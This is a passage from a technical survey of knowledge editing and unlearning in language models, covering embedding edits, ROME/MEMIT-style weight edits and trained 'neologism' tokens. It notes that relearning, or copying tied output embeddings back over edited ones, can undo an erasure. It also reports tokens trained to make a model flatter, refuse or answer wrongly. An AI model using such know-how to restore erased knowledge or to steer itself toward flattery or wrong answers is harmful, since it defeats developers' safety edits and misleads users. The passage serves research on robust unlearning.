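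*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) is more selective. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. It first finds features that are active on more tokens in the target texts than in harmless texts from the same field, then keeps those that are also much more strongly active in the target texts. It then trains a small set of added weights to suppress these features on the target texts and preserve the model's states elsewhere. In tests on hazardous biology, CRISP reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 68.3% to 30.9%, while RMU reduced it to 34.5%. Accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with CRISP and to 67.8% with RMU.

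Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) introduced PISCES in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. It edits the model's weights directly, without training the model. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to break these vectors into features and selects the features that make the concept's words more likely. In each vector where a selected feature is strong, it sets that feature to a negative value and writes the edited vector back into the model. After this edit, Gemma-2-2B-it kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on open questions about the concept and 84.1% on similar topics, compared with 21.8% and 77.2% for RMU.

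PISCES mainly stops a model from producing the right answer, and the model can often still recognise it when given options. When Suslik and colleagues tested Gemma with multiple-choice questions on a subset of eight concepts, it still answered 60.5% correctly after PISCES, down from 74.2%. Adding EMBER lowered this to 37.0%.

The fourth method, SNMF, applies a factorization like EMBER's to the activations inside the MLP layers. It follows *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025), in which each feature is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. The amount of a feature can never be negative, so every activation is a sum of parts. Suslik and colleagues translate each concept feature into a direction f of length one and weaken that direction in the layer's weights. For a vector v that the layer writes, the edit is

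v ← v − δ (v · f) f

They make a matching edit to the weights that are applied to the layer's input. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this kind of factorization has matched sparse autoencoders in small tests, but large-scale comparisons are still limited.

For embeddings, the factorization worked much better than sparse autoencoders. Suslik and colleagues applied a published autoencoder to Gemma's embeddings and found usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it found themes such as magic and witchcraft instead of the cluster of names. They attribute this to the autoencoder having been trained on text in context, where information about proper nouns is spread out, whereas the embedding matrix concentrates it in a few rows. Autoencoders trained directly on the embedding matrix found features for more concepts but still erased far less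 than EMBER.

### Gains from combining the two

Adding EMBER to RMU, CRISP and SNMF lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the target concept for every method on both models, by 8.1 points on average. Accuracy fell least for RMU on Llama, where it was already below chance, and most for SNMF on Llama, from 43.8% to 29.1%.

Knowledge of similar topics also survived better, even with the extra edit, with gains of 7.9 to 11.1 points in Gemma and 1.3 to 3.6 in Llama. This is probably because EMBER erased part of the concept, so the developers could choose gentler settings for the MLP edit.

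Results on open questions were more mixed. Gemma retained 2.1% of the answers about the concept after CRISP alone and 10.1% after CRISP with EMBER. Adding EMBER also raised accuracy on similar topics from 41.9% to 69.1%, since CRISP alone had suppressed a lot of knowledge it was supposed to keep.

The gains were most striking in the relearning test, in which Suslik and colleagues trained each erased model for two passes over paragraphs that contained no direct answers to the test questions.

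| Model and method | Concept accuracy after erasure, % | After relearning, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4 | 56 |
| Gemma, RMU + EMBER | 29.9 | 47 |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9 | 55 |
| Gemma, CRISP + EMBER | 29.2 | 42 |
| Llama, RMU | 22.8 | 70 |
| Llama, RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 47 |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9 | 76 |
| Llama, CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 52 |

RMU on Llama gives the cleanest comparison. The model scored about the same after erasure with or without EMBER, but relearning restored 47 points in one case and 25 in the other.

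SNMF combined with EMBER resisted relearning best. Relearning restored only 6 points in each model and left Llama at 35%. EMBER also did well on its own. On a subset of five concepts, Llama reached 52.6% after EMBER and relearning, compared with 67.9% after RMU and 74.2% after CRISP, although RMU and CRISP had initially erased more.

Suslik and colleagues conclude from these results that robust erasure requires precise edits to the embeddings, but the experiments show only that such edits help. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) instead argues that existing methods are fragile because they mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which retraining easily restores, and leave the minor components almost untouched. In tests on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, retrained models recovered less knowledge when the erasure method had targeted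 the minor components.

*RepSelect* (2026) also selects which parts of the representations to change. It reports that, after relearning, the reduction in the probability of the correct answer was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method, at equal damage to other knowledge. None of these methods has been compared directly with EMBER on the same concepts, so their relative strength is unknown. Embeddings may be one of several places where erasure can be made harder to undo.

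### Effects on other uses of an edited token

EMBER changes at most 86 tokens per concept in Gemma (0.034% of its vocabulary) and 174 in Llama (0.136%). Suslik and colleagues tested whether the model could still use these tokens in unrelated contexts. For each token, they had a language model write a question that contains the token but is unrelated to the target concept. Another model compared the answers before and after erasure and labelled the new answer "consistent", "semantic shift" (readable, but with different or missing information) or "incoherent".

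They also measured how exclusive each token is to its concept, using a standard score called TF-IDF:

score = (token's share of the concept's Wikipedia page) × ln(number of articles / number of articles containing the token)

A token scores high if it appears often on the concept's page and rarely in the 2,018 long Wikipedia articles used for comparison. *Hogwarts* is such a token, while *Harry* has many uses outside the novels.

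Incoherent answers occurred mostly with high-scoring tokens. After SNMF and EMBER had erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally. When asked to define romance, it described a musical genre instead of a feeling. A request for a romantic film, which contains the even more exclusive token *romantic*, made it repeat itself in a loop. After the erasure of Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry and the Roman emperor Septimius Severus, but it responded to a question about the main character in Harry Potter with a request for more context.

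This analysis is the closest the EMBER experiments come to addressing dedicated tokens. If a token is used almost entirely for one concept, a strong edit mostly damages that concept, as the developer intends. EMBER also tends to make larger edits, relative to the original embedding, to more exclusive tokens. However, the analysis compares exclusive tokens with shared ones rather than dedicated tokens with subword splits. These comparisons differ because the whole word *Harry* has many uses, while the fragment *demort* hardly occurs outside one name.

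The labels also overstate the damage for the most exclusive tokens. There is no neutral way to ask about *Hermione*, so the test question was "Who is Hermione?", and the judge counted the model's failure to answer as a semantic shift, even though that failure means the erasure succeeded. Incoherence also followed the same pattern for methods that do not change the embeddings, so EMBER cannot be its only cause.

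### Lost facts or unreadable tokens

Some of the answers suggest that the model no longer detects the edited token, because it responds as if the word were missing from the question. After CRISP and EMBER erased Halloween from Gemma, the model was asked to explain "the concept of a ghost" and explained the letter "A" instead. It answered the question about Hermione by saying that "who is" is very general.

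So EMBER may partly make a concept unreadable instead of removing the facts about it. Low accuracy after relearning doesn't rule this out, because two short passes at a low learning rate probably can't move a heavily over-subtracted embedding far back toward its original value, even if the facts in later layers are intact.

Based on the earlier detokenization results, a tester could check whether the facts are still in the model by spelling the name with smaller tokens, so that the model never looks up the edited embedding, and asking the same questions. If accuracy recovered, the facts would still be there. The published tests do not include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of EMBER's effect comes from lost knowledge.

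### Limits

EMBER edits only English tokens because it finds them using sentences from English Wikipedia. Suslik and colleagues expect the concept to remain accessible through its names in other languages. A developer could add sentences in those languages, but there would be fewer tokens to edit in a language whose names for the concept consist mostly of common pieces.

EMBER also leaves the output matrix unchanged, because even small edits to it badly degraded the models' writing. The model can still give *Hogwarts* a high score as the next token if something other than the edited embedding leads it there. Gemma's input and output embeddings are normally tied, so the unedited output matrix is a copy of the original input embeddings. Anyone with access to the weights could copy it over the edited embeddings and undo the erasure. Models with untied matrices do not have this weakness.

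Suslik and colleagues raise as an open question whether the method suits very rare or narrow concepts, since their embeddings may hold little of the relevant knowledge. This matters most for private individuals, whose names are rare and usually split into several tokens, but none of the 18 concepts is a private person.

The results also depend on the number of features. When Suslik and colleagues raised it from 200 to 400 for Llama, accuracy on eight concepts after EMBER rose from 28.3% to 54.3%, while other knowledge changed little. A poor choice therefore weakens erasure more than it damages the model, but a developer would have to test for this.

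### Embedding edits in other kinds of model

Two studies of models that do not generate text help show what editing embeddings can do by itself. *Parameter-Efficient Token Embedding Editing for Clinical Class-Level Unlearning* (Ait Hou, Borad and colleagues, 2026) examines classifiers that read hospital notes and predict which of six groups of diseases a patient has. A hospital might want a classifier to stop predicting one of these groups, for example because the training labels for it were unreliable.

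They selected the 256 tokens most closely associated with the unwanted disease group, using a score that is highest for tokens both frequent in the group's notes and specific to them. They then retrained these tokens' embeddings and the classifier's final layer, keeping everything else fixed. They measured success by the F1 score for the unwanted group, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases the classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The F1 score started at about 0.47.

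Retraining the embeddings alone lowered the score only to 0.276, and using 512 or 1,024 tokens did not help. Retraining the final layer as well lowered it to 0.0004, while changing only 0.19% of the model's parameters. Ait Hou and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a small set of token embeddings holds much of the information about a disease. But more than half of the original score remained after every edit limited to embeddings, which is evidence against that interpretation. The final layer computes a separate output for each disease group and could probably suppress one without any change to the embeddings, but the researchers did not test retraining it alone. They ran each experiment only once and did not try to restore the erased prediction.

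Embedding edits work better in image generators. In *Minimal, Local, and Robust*, He, Zhang and Zhao (2025) used them to change what a model assumes when a prompt doesn't specify a detail. For example, to make "bear" produce a polar bear, they adjust the embedding of *bear* until the text encoder, which reads the prompt, gives nearly the same output as for "polar bear". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, this changes 768 numbers, or 0.002% of the model.

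The edit succeeded in 93.2% of cases, compared with 87.2% for TIME, an earlier method that changes 2.2% of the model's weights. He and colleagues also used the method to balance the gender of people in images of six occupations. The share of women rose from 5.6% to 39.6% in images of a CEO and fell from 97.2% to 43.8% in images of a housekeeper. These edits show that an embedding can control an association, but because they replace one default with another, they don't show that editing an embedding erases what the rest of the model has learned.

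The failures in this study are more directly relevant to names split into several tokens. Given the same random seed, a prompt without an edited token produces exactly the same image as before the edit. But accuracy on prompts that the edit should not have affected fell from 88.6% to 77.1%, so the loss should come from prompts that share a token with the edited name.

He and colleagues show one such case. To make "ice cream" mean strawberry ice cream, they had to edit the embeddings of both *ice* and *cream*. The edit worked, but "a bucket of ice" then came out strawberry red too. They expect the same problem with "ice hockey" and "face cream". This is a single illustrated example and it involves whole words, but the same would presumably happen with shared word pieces, such as the *iens* in *sapiens* and *Aliens*.

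## Editing a concept spread over several subwords

EMBER can do little when a tokenizer splits a name into common pieces, because it leaves the embeddings of those pieces unchanged. Another family of methods acts after the early layers have combined the pieces. These methods edit the MLP layers to change what the model retrieves at the last token of the name. Researchers developed them for knowledge editing and have since adapted them to erase everything about a person.

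### The MLP as a memory

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares this to a memory with one entry per neuron. A neuron's weights in the first matrix form a key, which responds to a certain pattern in the text. Its weights in the second matrix form a value, which makes certain next tokens more likely. The better the text matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to its output.

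*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant of this idea. It treats the activations of all the neurons at one position as a single key k, and the whole second matrix W as the memory, from which the layer retrieves the value v = Wk. When the model processes *Space Needle*, the activations at *Needle* are the key, and the value contains the information the layer retrieves about the building.

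"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests which token position matters when a model recalls a fact. It reports an experiment that ran GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and the second added random noise to the embeddings of every token in the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. The third run kept the noise but restored the internal state at one token and one layer to its value from the normal run. Restoring the state at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring an MLP output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring an attention output recovered only 1.6.

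A language model processes text from left to right, so the last token of a subject's name is the first position where the whole name is available. In *Space Needle*, the model has not yet processed *Needle* when it reaches *Space*. Words after the name cannot affect the key at the last token, so an edit there can apply to any question about the subject.

### Writing a new value with ROME

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (rank-one model editing), first computes the key k\*. It runs the name "Space Needle" through the model after each of 50 short random passages and averages the activations at the name's last token, so that the key depends less on the text before the name.

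ROME then looks for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It adjusts the layer's output at that token by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C is a matrix estimated from Wikipedia text that records which directions are common among keys. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. Multiplying it by any other key k shows how far the edit spreads:

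Ŵk = Wk + s(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The number s is the share of the edit that the other key receives. As an invented example, let C be the identity matrix, and suppose a developer edits a fact about Peter Jackson, whose key is (2, 1). If Jesse Jackson's key is (2, −1), then s = (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and his key receives 60% of the change. If the Louvre's key is (−1, 2), then s = 0 and the edit does not affect it. A shared last token is therefore harmless only if the early layers have made the two keys different enough. If the model combines the subwords of a rare name poorly, the name's key may stay close to those of other names with the same ending.

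Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% on the edited statements but lowered the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

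*SUIT* (2025) measured where edits disturb the model's processing of facts that were not meant to change. The disturbance was generally largest at the last token of a name, such as *ner* in *Donner* or *OS* in *NOS*. So an edit is most likely to affect other names at the same position that makes it effective.

### Which token and which layer

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every combination of token and layer in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

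Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) show in *Everything Is Editable* how much the choice of token affects editing. On KEBench, a set of questions for testing edits, they moved the edit from the subject's last token to the question's last token. They did the same with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once.

| Method and edited position | Original question, % correct | Rephrased question, % correct |
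|---|---|---|
| ROME, end of subject | 77.9 | 68.4 |
| ROME, end of question | 44.1 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT, end of subject | 74.8 | 64.3 |
| MEMIT, end of question | 37.6 | 27.1 |

Moving the edit reduced both methods' scores on rephrased questions by a larger proportion. A likely reason is that the activations at the end of a question depend on its wording as well as on the name.

Editing at the end of a question can still work if the edit changes more of the model. Deng and colleagues' own method, UnKE, retrains a whole transformer layer, including its attention, to produce a new state at the question's last token while keeping the states at the other tokens unchanged. They designed it for long free-form answers, where it is often unclear which words count as the subject.

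The evidence for choosing one particular layer is weaker. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits generalised best around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. But when Deng and colleagues moved MEMIT's edits to different groups of five layers, the edits' success changed little, and they concluded that knowledge is spread across the network. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) found that the layer identified by the noise test also depends on the wording. For the Eiffel Tower's location, three phrasings gave layers 12, 16 and 20.

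They also found signs that ROME overrides a fact instead of rewriting it where the model originally stored it. Before an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and tokens related to the country first appeared among the model's ten leading candidates at layer 39 of 48. After an edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. If ROME had updated the original memory, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one example, but it suggests that the old fact may remain in the weights, which a developer who wants to erase knowledge would need to rule out.

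### Making thousands of edits with MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits interfere when a developer makes many of them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed MEMIT to insert a whole batch. They place the keys of the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁ and the wanted values in a matrix M₁. The change to the weights is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − W₀K₁

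W₀ is the original matrix, and R is the difference between the values the developer wants and those the layer currently outputs. C₀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is scaled by a factor that sets how strongly MEMIT preserves existing knowledge. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts, whereas ROME requires the new value to be exact.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in turn. At each layer, it divides the change still needed at layer 8 by the number of layers left to edit, so it adds one sixth of the change at layer 3, one fifth of the remainder at layer 4, and so on.

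After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the right answer for 96.7% of the edited facts and 89.7% of rephrased questions. When ROME was applied one fact at a time, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 27.0% before editing, 26.6% after MEMIT's edits, and 0.9% after ROME's.

### When several facts share a key

The 10,000 facts were mostly about different subjects. MEMIT does much worse with several facts about one subject, because the key depends only on the name and the text before it. "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" have the same key at *Smith*, but each needs a different value. Dong, Shen and Xia call this a key collision.

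The formula shows what happens. Suppose a batch contains n facts with the same key k, and r₁ to rₙ are the changes that the facts require. Let a = kᵀC₀⁻¹k, a positive number that is large if k is unusual among existing keys. The value recalled for k then changes by

Δk = (r₁ + … + rₙ) × a / (1 + na)

When a is large, this is close to the average of the n changes. The layer can return only one value for John Smith, so MEMIT's edit is a compromise between the changes for his father, his employer and everything else in the batch.

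In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) measured the damage with 100 invented facts about John Smith. For comparison, they used the same relations and answers with 100 different subjects. When all the facts shared one subject, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at two edits and fell below 50% at ten. The number of edits made almost no difference when the subjects were different. The table shows the results for 100 edits.

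| Model | MEMIT, different subjects, % | MEMIT, same subject, % | MEMIT-Merge, same subject, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99 | 31 | 67 |
| GPT-J-6B | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 38 | 71 |

The proposed remedy, MEMIT-Merge, searches for one value that makes the model give all the wanted answers about a subject. This can work because a value can carry several attributes, and later layers can use the rest of the question to select the relevant one. MEMIT-Merge kept its success rate above 90% at batch sizes where MEMIT's fell to around 50%, but it could not handle 100 facts.

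Two other results support the explanation. Fine-tuning, which does not use keys, was about as successful with one subject as with many. When Dong and colleagues varied the prompts to move the keys further apart, MEMIT's success rate rose with the distance between them.

Collisions also occur when a developer makes the edits one after another. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that the keys for two facts about the same subject had a cosine similarity close to 1, and that later edits undid earlier ones. They saw this with ROME, MEMIT and a related method, PMET. CounterFact had hidden the problem because it averages only 1.1 facts per subject, so they built a test set that averages 4.9.

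Protecting earlier edits cannot solve this. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) analyses methods that add the keys of all past edits to the matrix in MEMIT's formula, so that new edits avoid disturbing the old ones. The paper's own version still worked after 10,000 successive edits. But if a new fact has the same key as one earlier edit, the basic form of this update multiplies the new change by a / (1 + 2a), which is always less than half, so the model again ends up with a compromise.

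Editing at the last token of a name is therefore better suited to changing the whole entity than to changing a single fact about it. A dedicated token would have the same limitation. It gives the name one embedding and one position, but the key at that position is still the same whichever fact the question is about. A dedicated token therefore wouldn't help someone target a person's home address for removal without also affecting their profession.

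### Erasing a whole entity

A shared key is much less of a problem if the developer wants to erase everything about a person, because every question about that person should then get the same answer, "I don't know." *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a method called CAE.

CAE collects facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into prompts and has a language model paraphrase them. It computes a key for each prompt at the last token of the name and selects a varied subset, since about 70 prompts per person are enough. For each prompt, it searches for a change to the internal state that makes the model express ignorance. A penalty keeps each edited state close to the average of those already found, because the changes might otherwise point in conflicting directions and leave some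 facts accessible. CAE writes the results into the weights with MEMIT's formula.

Han and colleagues tested this by erasing knowledge about 100 people included in RWKU, a benchmark for erasing knowledge about real people. Lower scores on questions about the person mean better erasure. In Llama-3-8B, CAE lowered this score from 79.6 to 15.9, while MEMIT, adapted to the same task, lowered it to 26.6. The score for closely related knowledge fell from 90.7 to 72.2 with CAE and to 76.4 with MEMIT, so CAE erased more but also did somewhat more damage.

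They also compared edits at the last token of the name with edits at the last token of the prompt, for ten people. Before erasure, Llama-3.1 scored an average of 66.2 on questions about the person, and Llama-3 scored 76.9.

| Model and edited position | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial prompts | Average | Related knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, end of name | 11.6 | 8.6 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 48.1 |
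| Llama-3.1, end of prompt | 14.1 | 7.6 | 19.8 | 13.8 | 45.7 |
| Llama-3, end of name | 10.2 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 12.9 | 53.5 |
| Llama-3, end of prompt | 16.7 | 6.3 | 19.7 | 14.2 | 51.4 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the end of the name is the better target, but the evidence is weak. The averages for the two positions differ by less than 1.5 points, and edits at the end of the prompt did better on direct questions in both models. In a separate test on Llama-3, the average ranged from 12.6 to 14.7 when only the order of the prompts changed, which is more than the gap between the two positions.

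This contrasts sharply with KEBench, where moving the edit lowered the scores of ROME and MEMIT by more than 30 points. The difference is probably because CAE learns from dozens of differently worded prompts with the same target. An edit at the end of the prompt therefore relies much less on generalising from one wording, and it always comes after the whole name.

CAE works less well when a question does not contain the person's name. On Llama-3, the score for simple questions fell from 0.72 to 0.09, but the score for reversed questions, where the name is the answer, fell only from 0.88 to 0.30. Meng and colleagues noted the same limitation in ROME, where changing both "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" takes two edits because the model stores them separately. Scores for questions in other languages fell to about half their original level, which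 is consistent with a name having different tokens in another script.

Erasing one person also affected others. Han and colleagues erased five people in succession and report that earlier erasures remained intact. In their figures, erasing Bruce Lee also lowered Jackie Chan's score from 0.79 to 0.57, before they had edited Jackie Chan. Erasing Jackie Chan then lowered the next person's score from 0.76 to 0.26.

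None of these experiments included a relearning test. CAE trains the model to produce "I don't know" responses, so a low score could mean that the model still encodes the facts but has learned not to output them.

### Does the number of tokens in a name matter?

No known study breaks down the success of editing or erasure by the number of tokens in the subject's name. The closest evidence comes from a failure of ROME in which a single edit ruins the whole model.

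In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that ROME edits made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse almost only when the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. They traced the collapse to an inconsistency in ROME's code, which computed one copy of the key from the subject after random passages, as intended, and another from the subject alone. In these models, the first token of any text has unusual activations, so the two copies hardly overlapped for a one-token subject. This shrank the denominator in ROME's formula to 0.04, compared with an average of 9.60 in normal edits to GPT-2 XL. Dividing by such a small number made the update enormous, and the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,085.

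Benz and colleagues confirmed the pattern on new examples in GPT-2 XL. An edit that moved China to Antarctica, with *China* as the first token of the prompt, multiplied perplexity by 50. Edits to *Sri Lanka*, which starts its prompt but has more than one token, and to *Germany*, a single token in the middle of its prompt, caused no similar damage.

This is the only documented case where the number of tokens in a name decides the outcome of an edit, and the split name does better. The underlying cause, however, is the name's position at the start of the text. Llama and Mistral models avoid the problem because their tokenizers place a special marker before the text, and they collapsed too when Yang and colleagues removed it. Using the intended key throughout also prevents the collapse, but in GPT-2 XL the edits to these subjects then worked only if other text came before the name.

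Names split into many tokens may be harder to edit, though the evidence is indirect. In Busigin and Pinter's detokenization experiments, GPT-J did not join most four-token words until layer 5. MEMIT starts editing that model at layer 3, where the key for a four-token name may still be incomplete. Similarly, GPT-2 XL joined such words only at about the layer that Benz and colleagues edited with ROME. A test of this idea would have to compare short and long names that are equally common.

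### Long answers

Tokenization also affects an edit's target, the answer that the developer wants the model to give. Standard tests measure little of this effect because their answers are so short. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that, in a version of CounterFact, 20,534 of the 20,877 answers were one token long in Qwen's vocabulary and the other 343 were two.

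To study longer answers, the same paper assembled 53,287 facts from the KAMEL dataset, about 22,000 of which have answers of four or more tokens. It replaced each answer with another of the same type and length. This still does not isolate the effect of length, because the one-token answers are concentrated in a few relations, whose answers are often short country names. Comparing subjects with and without dedicated tokens would have the same problem.

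Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AnyEdit*, found that MEMIT and its variant AlphaEdit, which is designed to protect existing knowledge better, performed significantly worse once the target text exceeded 30 tokens. Both methods change the internal state at one token and rely on that change to determine the whole answer. The change has less influence on tokens further away, and each additional token is another chance for an error. If a model got each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete a 30-token answer correctly 55% of the time and a 100-token answer 13% of the time.

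AnyEdit divides the answer into chunks. It gives the model the question and the chunks so far, then edits the state at the last token of that text so that the model produces the next chunk. On a benchmark of long answers, Llama-3-8B scored 93.0 out of 100 for word overlap with the target text after AnyEdit, compared with 30.5 after MEMIT and 23.7 with no edit. It scored 93.3 after UnKE, which retrains a whole layer. Adding AnyEdit's procedure to existing methods increased editing time by about a quarter.

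Some tokens in a long answer are harder to edit than others, so length is only part of the difficulty. *DynEdit* (2026) measured how uncertain a model was about each token of a long answer before editing. The tokens with the highest uncertainty were the hardest to edit and the most likely to carry the main content, so the method concentrates its edits on those tokens.

Erasure can avoid most of these problems because the new answer can be as short as "unknown". Removing a long memorised passage may be harder because an edit that stops the model from beginning the passage could leave the rest accessible to anyone who supplies the opening lines.

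## Steering a model through word embeddings and new tokens

EMBER, ROME and their successors change weights that a model already has. A developer can instead leave those weights unchanged, add a new token to the vocabulary and train only its embedding. The new token, called a neologism, serves as a word for a chosen behaviour, such as giving short answers. Besides steering a model, neologisms show how much control a single dedicated token can provide.

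### How neologism learning works

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) introduced the method in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and language models divide the world into different concepts, and that each side needs new words for the other's concepts.

The developer adds an entry w to the vocabulary and a row e_w to the embedding matrix, usually copied from the embedding of a neutral word, and freezes all the model's other weights. They add a request such as "Give me a w answer" to ordinary questions, each paired with a preferred answer that shows the desired behaviour and a rejected answer that does not. Gradient descent adjusts e_w until the model favours the preferred answers. Users can then write w in their own prompts.

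Prompt tuning, an older method, also trains input vectors for a frozen model but puts them in front of every input. A neologism appears only where the user writes it, and the user can combine it with other words, as in "not w".

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained their words with a loss called APO-up. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write it out term by term. Let a_c be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, and a_r the same amount for the rejected answer. The loss is then

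L = −log σ(β(a_c − a_r)) − log σ(βa_c)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant, which Park and colleagues set to 0.2. The first term falls as the gap between the two answers grows. On its own, it would allow training to make both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one fell further. The second term penalises this. For example, a_c = 10 and a_r = −10 give a loss of about 0.15. The values a_c = −10 and a_r = −30 have the same gap but give 2.15, which is worse than the 1.39 at the start of training.

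Training e_w cannot change the model's output probabilities for a prompt that does not contain w, because the model never looks up e_w and all the other numbers in the calculation stay the same.

This also requires that the model cannot output the new word. Hewitt and colleagues ensure this by keeping the output limited to the original vocabulary. Park and colleagues let the model output the new token, which then takes some share p of the probability at each step. Every other token's probability is multiplied by 1 − p, so their ratios to one another stay the same.

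### Control from a single row

In a small early demonstration, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim asked a Gemma model to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. They then trained a new word to elicit varied answers, which made the guesses much more diverse.

Hewitt and colleagues then trained words for seven behaviours in Gemma-3-4B-IT, using 700 questions with three pairs of answers each. They had a stronger model write the preferred answers and tested each word on 100 other questions. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap each word closed between the model's default behaviour and the training examples.

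| Behaviour | Measure | Default | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | Words | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36 |
| Short answers | Words | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105 |
| One sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98 |
| Overusing "like" | % of words | 0.3 | 9.0 | 9.3 | 103 |
| Flattery | Rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103 |
| Refusal | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95 |
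| Wrong answers | Rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103 |

Six of the seven words reproduced the training behaviour almost completely or slightly exceeded it. The exception was the word for long answers, which added 268 words to the average answer instead of the 734 added in the training examples.

When Hewitt and colleagues trained the words with a loss that only raised the probability of the preferred answers and ignored the rejected ones, the words closed 70% of the gap on average instead of 92%. On five of the behaviours, showing the model ten examples in the prompt closed an average of 46% of the gap, while the trained words closed 101%. The much larger Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 96% from examples alone, so a trained embedding may be most useful for models that are poor at learning from a prompt.

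Words trained with a single fixed request closed only 75% of the gap when the request was worded differently. Training with sixteen different requests, including negated ones, and generally for ten times as many steps raised this to 96%.

### Asking the model to define the word

Hewitt and colleagues also asked the model what its new words meant. Although it had been given only examples of the behaviour and no definitions, it described "wrong" answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", which is roughly right.

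Such a description could be a lucky guess, so they put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behaviour followed. They asked the model twelve questions about each word and used Gemini-2.5-Flash to condense the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. This may overstate how well the model can explain a word, because Gemini's instruction could also be based on behaviour displayed in the replies. For example, when asked about the word for overusing "like", the model filled its replies with "like".

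Single synonyms did worse. On average, the first one the model listed closed 25% of the gap and the best one closed 39%. Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked for no obvious reason. For example, "lack" was a synonym for the single-sentence word, and asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word.

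The synonym lists also seem to reflect each embedding's starting point. The word for overusing "like" began as a copy of "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. An embedding can apparently take on a new function while keeping much of its old meaning, so a model's own definition is weak evidence of what a token does.

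### Comparison with fine-tuning

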